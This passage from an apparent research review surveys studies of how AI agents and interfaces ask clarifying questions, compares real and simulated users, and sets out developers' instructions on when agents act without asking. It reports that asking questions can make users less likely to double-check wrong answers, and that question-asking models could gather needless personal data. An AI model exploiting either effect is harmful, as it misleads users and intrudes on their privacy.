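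A learner that notices a person hasn't mentioned a topic still has to decide what the omission means. One of the robot methods described earlier treats an unmentioned feature as irrelevant, while another allows that the person may have neglected it. The agent in *Why This and Not That?* (Tarvirdians, Hung and Oertel, 2026) asked the person instead. Sixty-two people facing a major life decision talked it through with the agent, which sorted their thoughts into feelings and values, practical constraints, and past experience. When one category dominated, the agent pointed this out, asked why, and let the person choose what to discuss next.

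This happened 232 times. In 28% of cases, people said they had deliberately concentrated on what mattered most. In 20% they described a personal tendency, such as rationalising their emotions instead of facing them, and in 14% they named an emotion. Others mentioned the nature of the decision (11%) or their usual way of thinking (9%), and in 7% of cases they couldn't give a reason. Tarvirdians and colleagues acknowledge that people may invent such explanations after the fact. Still, the answers are evidence against treating silence as indifference, since people cited a deliberate choice in only a minority of cases. The agent could not have worked out the reasons from the conversation alone, because in one group of 19 cases that looked much the same to it, people gave eight different kinds of reason.

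Without the question, the agent would have moved to whichever category the person had discussed least. People chose that category 45% of the time, compared with about 33% for a random choice among the three. When they continued the conversation, they moved away from the dominant category 74% of the time, compared with about 67% for random choice. So the question revealed something about people's reasons, but the study is weak evidence that it broadened their thinking.

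### Questions that create the answer

In *Elicitive User Interfaces*, Kim, Xia and colleagues (2026) studied questions built into software. Their system generated an interface for whatever task a person chose, such as planning a trip, and added prompts to it. A prompt might be a question mark beside a chart or a set of alternative layouts. Twelve people used the system for three sessions each and acted on 42% of the 330 prompts. Of the preferences they rated, 63% came to mind only when they saw the prompt. One participant said that without the alternatives, "I would probably have been satisfied and just used it".

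This supports the idea that people often can't state a preference until they see something to react to. It also shows how much the system can influence the answer, since 79% of the choices at the prompts were among the options shown. A choice between four layouts doesn't reveal whether the person would have liked a fifth one better. Participants did not tend to make the same choices in later sessions, although there were only six comparable pairs of choices.

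Participants thought aloud, which also revealed eleven preferences that they had but never expressed. One person wanted to merge three tabs but was "too lazy to edit that". A usage log of that session would look the same as if the person had been content with the tabs.

Holter, Sevastjanova and colleagues warn in *Let Me Clarify* (2026) that too much guidance from a system can steer people towards particular aspects of a topic. They study descriptions such as "original" or "interesting", which different people apply differently. People largely agreed on which descriptions were most open to interpretation, and those descriptions did receive more varied interpretations. A system could therefore predict from the wording alone that it is worth asking what someone means by "original", but this would not help with a topic the person never mentioned.

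### What people can and will answer

People can usually answer a question about their own work. In *Conversational Interaction for LLM-Based Clinical Text-to-SQL* (2026), healthcare professionals used ordinary language to search a clinical database. The system asked for clarification after 24.8% of the questions they worded themselves, but after less than 2% of those worded by the researchers or the system. Of 42 clarification exchanges, 40 succeeded, 36 of them after a single round. The other two came at the end of a session, and the user didn't reply.

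The format of the questions affects how tiring they are. *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning* (2026) compares three ways of personalising an assistive robot for people with paralysis. Participants took about four minutes to fill in a questionnaire and about six to comment freely on what they saw the robot do, yet they rated commenting as less demanding. Comparing pairs of settings left them severely fatigued, and they completed only about 41 pairs before the 30-minute limit. A method that needs forty comparisons may therefore be impractical, although participants in Merker and colleagues' robot study found ten easy.

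Participants in the interface study acted on 24% of prompts the first time they saw them, but on only 13–15% of those that reappeared after they had ignored them. They acted on half of the prominent prompts and 37% of the discreet ones. Their complaints were mostly about which questions the system asked and when. One found some of the questions too obvious, another wondered why an important question came only after the relevant decision, and a third wanted "better questions, not more questions". Participants rated the prompts they ignored as almost exactly as welcome as those they used (3.97 and 3.98 out of 5), so ignoring a prompt didn't mean that they resented it.

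Kim and colleagues suggest adapting questions to the person more than to the task, because differences between people accounted for 43% of the variation in how welcome questions were, and differences between tasks for 4%. These figures are weak evidence, because with 12 people, three tasks and 36 sessions, chance alone would produce about 31% for people and 6% for tasks, and the differences were not statistically significant.

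People's opinion of an assistant's questions also depends on whether they see the result. In *What Makes a Question Curious?* (2026), participants read other people's messages to a chatbot and chose between a direct answer and two kinds of question. They often preferred the direct answer, especially when the user wanted something explained, and were more open to questions about advice, dilemmas and creative work. Like the raters who score single replies for training, they never saw the better answer that a question might have led to. In *Is That Clear?* (2026), participants answered the assistant's questions themselves and then judged its responses. They felt better understood and more satisfied than participants whose assistant asked nothing, and they didn't find the responses harder to evaluate. However, they didn't rate the responses as significantly more useful (5.6 against 5.4).

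The same participants also reported less need to double-check the assistant's work. This is worrying because people in the experiment rated incorrect responses only 0.35 points less useful than correct ones. If an assistant asks a sensible question about one detail but gets another wrong, its user might be less likely to catch the mistake than if the assistant had asked nothing.

### Real people and simulated users on the same tasks

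The best evidence on simulated users comes from studies that replace them with people and keep everything else the same. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* compares 451 people with 31 simulators on 165 customer-service tasks, all with the same agent. On a 0-to-100 index of similarity to human users, the best simulator scored 76, while separate groups of people scored about 93 when compared with each other. Simulated users also rated the agent higher than people did, with GPT-5.1's overall ratings too high by 18% of the scale.

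In *Lost in Simulation* (2026), the agent asked questions in 56.3% of its turns with real people and 51.8% of its turns with simulated users. People asked questions in only 9.8% of their turns, about half as often as simulated users did. An agent tuned on simulated users may therefore rely on more help from users than real people will give.

Li and colleagues tried replacing their participants with GPT-4 playing invented people. The simulations correctly indicated which ways of questioning worked better when the topic was articles or email addresses, but not when it was the ethics of stealing bread. A short description of a person was apparently enough for GPT-4 to simulate their reading habits but not their moral judgement.

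Even the human side of these comparisons is partly artificial, because the 451 people played customers whose goals the researchers had written. These people always knew what they wanted, so the comparisons can show how people phrase and withhold information they have, but not what happens when an agent asks a customer something the customer has never thought about.

### What developers tell their models

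Anthropic says that it trains Claude to ask clarifying questions when a task is ambiguous, and encourages other developers to do the same. It also advises regulators against requiring people to approve every action, because it argues this would slow work down without necessarily making it safer.

Developers also give agents written instructions, which can differ in how readily they tell agents to act without asking. *Codex CLI vs Claude Code on autonomy* (2026), by the software consultancy nilenso, compares the instructions built into two coding agents. Those for OpenAI's Codex told it to assume that the user wanted it to change code or run tools unless the request clearly indicated otherwise, and to try to resolve obstacles itself. A section of Claude Code's instructions encouraged more caution about acting without a request. Either policy can be reasonable. Acting without asking can make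 sense in coding because a wrong guess is often easy to undo and the developer may not be available to answer questions.

Zhang and colleagues recommend that developers adjust how often a model asks questions to suit the application. They also want developers to restrict questions about sensitive matters and give users a clear way to decline, since a model trained to ask could collect personal information it doesn't need.

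All of this guidance depends on some sign of trouble, such as an ambiguous request or an obstacle, but a rule that nobody mentioned gives none. To cover that case, a developer would have to tell the agent to ask an open question, such as "Is there anything I must not change?", before starting work that would be hard to undo.
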